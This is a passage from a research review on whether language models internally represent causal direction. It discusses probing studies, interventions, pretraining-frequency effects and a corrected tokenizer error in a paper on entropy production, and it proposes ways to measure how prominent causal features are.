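*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) makes the strongest claim that models represent causal direction. Ding and Zhang trained linear probes only on questions whose evidence agrees with common knowledge, then tested them on 80 CLadder questions whose evidence contradicts it, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes' answers matched the evidence at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no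 answers matched it only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

Selectivity against randomly shuffled labels was 0.30 to 0.36, which implies that the control probes scored between 61% and 70%. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so memorization may explain part of the result.

Interventions on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave mixed results. Ding and Zhang measured how much its predictions changed when a question swapped cause and effect. Removing the directions they had found in the model's activations cut that change by 96%, compared with 32% for directions from nonsense questions and almost nothing for random ones. But shifting the activation along those directions didn't reliably change the answer the model gave. Replacing the whole activation with one from a similar commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, although the replacement may carry over the other question's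 answer.

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the direction they measured was partly mixed up with the format of the questions, so they wrote stricter tests. These included pairs with identical observations that differ only in what happened when someone intervened, much like the chain and the fork. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got every one of these right, and so did the probe. This is better evidence that causal direction is readable, but the gap between the accuracy of the probe and that of the model's answers disappeared in the best-controlled test.

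When the researchers left both kinds of matched pair out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one kind fell to 8%, while the model's answers stayed perfect. Probes also transferred poorly between wordings, with an average accuracy of 67%. They seem to have found signals of causal direction specific to a style of question rather than a general one. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

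*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) ran a related test with a stricter split. It trained probes to distinguish direct from delayed effects in records of interventions, then tested them on records describing kinds of procedure that were absent from their training data. One control used only the words of the question. The last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still contained substantial information about the mechanism.

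### Causal relations compared with other relations

Few studies compare causal information with other kinds of information in the same model. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (Eichin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does so for 23 models, many of them base models. It sorts relations between passages in 13 languages into 17 classes. Its probes use attention scores, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones.

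The best probe was right about 58% of the time, compared with 48% for a system built for the task. In the model examined layer by layer, relations that organize a text, such as lists, and relations that manage a topic were easier to detect than temporal relations or the broad group that includes causes. That group also contains contrasts and evaluations, so its low score doesn't measure causation alone. Within it, contrasts and purposes were easiest to detect, while explanations were consistently hard.

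A causal probe could also pick up order by mistake. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models all of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, then showed them two passages and asked which had come first. Accuracy reached at least 70% when the passages were far apart.

Accuracy barely changed when the team shuffled the text in blocks of four sentences, but it should have dropped if the models had worked out the order from the plot. The models relied mainly on a single direction in one attention head, a component that retrieves information from earlier tokens. Removing that direction lowered accuracy by 10–15%. The team had identified it with a list of random nouns, so it couldn't depend on any story.

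This signal tracks where a passage appears in the text, not when its events happened. But in a story told in order, causes usually come before their effects both in the text and in time, so a probe trained on such stories could score well by reading text position. The sentences in the table guard against this because each event is the cause in two of them, once mentioned first and once mentioned second.

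### Corpus frequency and a misleading name

What a model represents clearly also depends on how often its training text mentions it. Merullo and colleagues tested this for 24 kinds of fact in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using pairs such as a country and its largest city. For each kind, they tried to approximate the model's route from the subject to the answer with a simple formula:

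o ≈ Ws + b

Here, s is the activation for the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and o is the activation from which the model produces the answer, "trumpet". W and b stay the same for every musician. To test the formula, the researchers used it to edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". They call the share of successful edits "causality".

Across kinds of fact, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and answer occurred together in the training text. The correlation was lower with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). The score's name could seriously mislead readers, because it refers to the researchers' intervention on the activations and the score doesn't measure causal content. For example, a model can score close to 1 on capitals, even though France doesn't cause Paris.

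Eight checkpoints of OLMo, saved after 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, showed when these representations formed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the score was usually above 0.9 once the pairs in a category had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the threshold was about 4,000 times. It made little difference whether a category reached that count early or late in training.

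Nobody appears to have run the same test on causes and effects. The exact phrase "smoking causes lung cancer" appears more than 13,000 times in Dolma, which is probably frequent enough, but the formula suits relations with one right answer, and smoking has many effects. A model can also answer correctly without a simple representation. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although only 44% of the edits worked and each star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average.

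### When a measured difference has another source

Even a carefully matched comparison of causal and non-causal text can be misleading. The physicist T. Sagawa compared the probability a model assigns to a text with the probability it assigns to the same sentences in reverse order. The difference was larger for causal texts. Sagawa interpreted this difference as a form of entropy production, which in physics measures how irreversible a process is.

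*Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (Taguchi, 2026) tested that interpretation on two new collections of four-sentence texts. In the causal texts, each event caused the next. In the non-causal texts, no event caused, enabled or prevented another. Every sentence was in the simple past and repeated the same noun phrase. The texts contained no connectives, pronouns, time expressions or causal words such as "cause" or "lead". An invented causal text in this style might begin, "The cellar pump swallowed a handful of gravel from the floor. The cellar pump seized with several blades jammed against the casing."

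Language models wrote the texts. Two models from other companies then received each text's sentences in random order and listed the causal links. Taguchi kept only the texts for which both lists matched the plan, which left 417 causal and 430 non-causal texts.

Four sentences have 24 possible orders. For each text, Taguchi ranked the written order among them by how much more probable it was than its own reverse, on a scale from 0 to 1. If order made no difference, the typical rank would be 0.5. These are the median ranks for the smallest and largest of the five base models tested:

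| Model and collection | Causal texts | Non-causal texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written by Claude and Gemini | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, written by Claude and Gemini | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, written by ChatGPT | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-4B, written by ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The models are biased toward cause-before-effect order even when no word marks the link. This is useful evidence about pretraining because all five are base models, and GPT-2 dates from 2019, when people still wrote almost all the text on the web.

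For Qwen3-4B on the Claude and Gemini texts, the written order ranks 0.229 above the middle in causal texts, and 0.208 of that is absent from non-causal texts. Taguchi therefore attributes 91% of the effect to causal order. Across all the models and collections, including Sagawa's, this share ranged from 62% to 127%. (It exceeds 100% when non-causal texts rank below the middle.)

Yet when Taguchi left out a space at the start of each text, the share fell to between 0% and 21%. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, use one token for "The" at the start of a text and another for "The" after a space. Without the added space, every rearrangement that began with a different sentence contained two tokens in the wrong form. The written order had none, so it ranked high in both kinds of text, which hid most of the difference between them. The paper's first version contained this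 mistake and reached the opposite conclusion, and Taguchi withdrew it.

With the tokens corrected, the difference between causal and non-causal texts is real, but Taguchi finds that it isn't evidence of entropy production. Two models that can fill in a text from left to right or right to left allowed a comparison that is closer to the physical definition because it keeps the sentences in place. This comparison barely separated the two kinds of text, while the original measure separated them clearly in the same models.

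The difference may not be specific to causation either. The collections include no texts in which events follow a fixed order without causing one another, such as a person eating breakfast, lunch and dinner. Without such texts for comparison, the results could reflect a preference for events in their natural order.

### Measuring prominence

Most of these studies ask whether causal information is present. A rarely used feature can be perfectly readable, so its prominence needs other measurements.

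Researchers could measure how early in training causal structure becomes readable by applying the same probe and control to many checkpoints and noting when selectivity reaches half its final value. Accuracy alone would be a poor guide. For OLMo-2-7B, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that probes for a word's dictionary form were more accurate early in training than at the end, while selectivity rose throughout.

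Features for causal direction will probably appear later in training than simpler ones. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), features in early checkpoints mostly detected word endings and irregular plurals, and more abstract features came later. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) likewise found features for single tokens before features for concepts. Observing when a feature appears requires checkpoints from early enough in training. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) examined the model Apertus only after substantial pretraining, when the patterns of interest were already there.

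Measuring how easily a feature can be read from a model's activations gives more detail than a yes-or-no result. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) does this by counting the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. Fewer bits mean the feature is easier to read.

Next-token loss is the measure closest to pretraining. Researchers could remove the causal direction while the model reads ordinary text and record how much the average loss rises. If removal adds 0.5 to the loss at one token in 100 and nothing elsewhere, the average rises by only 0.005. Removing a topic feature might add 0.02 at every token, which would raise the average four times as much even though the effect on any single prediction is smaller than 0.5. A fair comparison would therefore report both the average rise over all tokens and the rise at tokens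 that follow a causal link.

Researchers should run the same tests on topic, word order and time order in the same model, with random directions as a baseline. Since these features overlap with causation, they should remove time order first and check whether removing causal direction harms the model's performance further. The limited evidence so far suggests that causal relations are less prominent than some others. They were harder to read than lists and topic changes in Eichin and colleagues' study, and harder to recover in Miao and Kan's. Neither study measured how these relations affect next-token loss.

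These measurements would be most useful for comparing two base models, one trained on text with causal wording and the other on text without it. The comparison could show whether a causal direction forms as early and becomes as prominent when the training text never states causal links.
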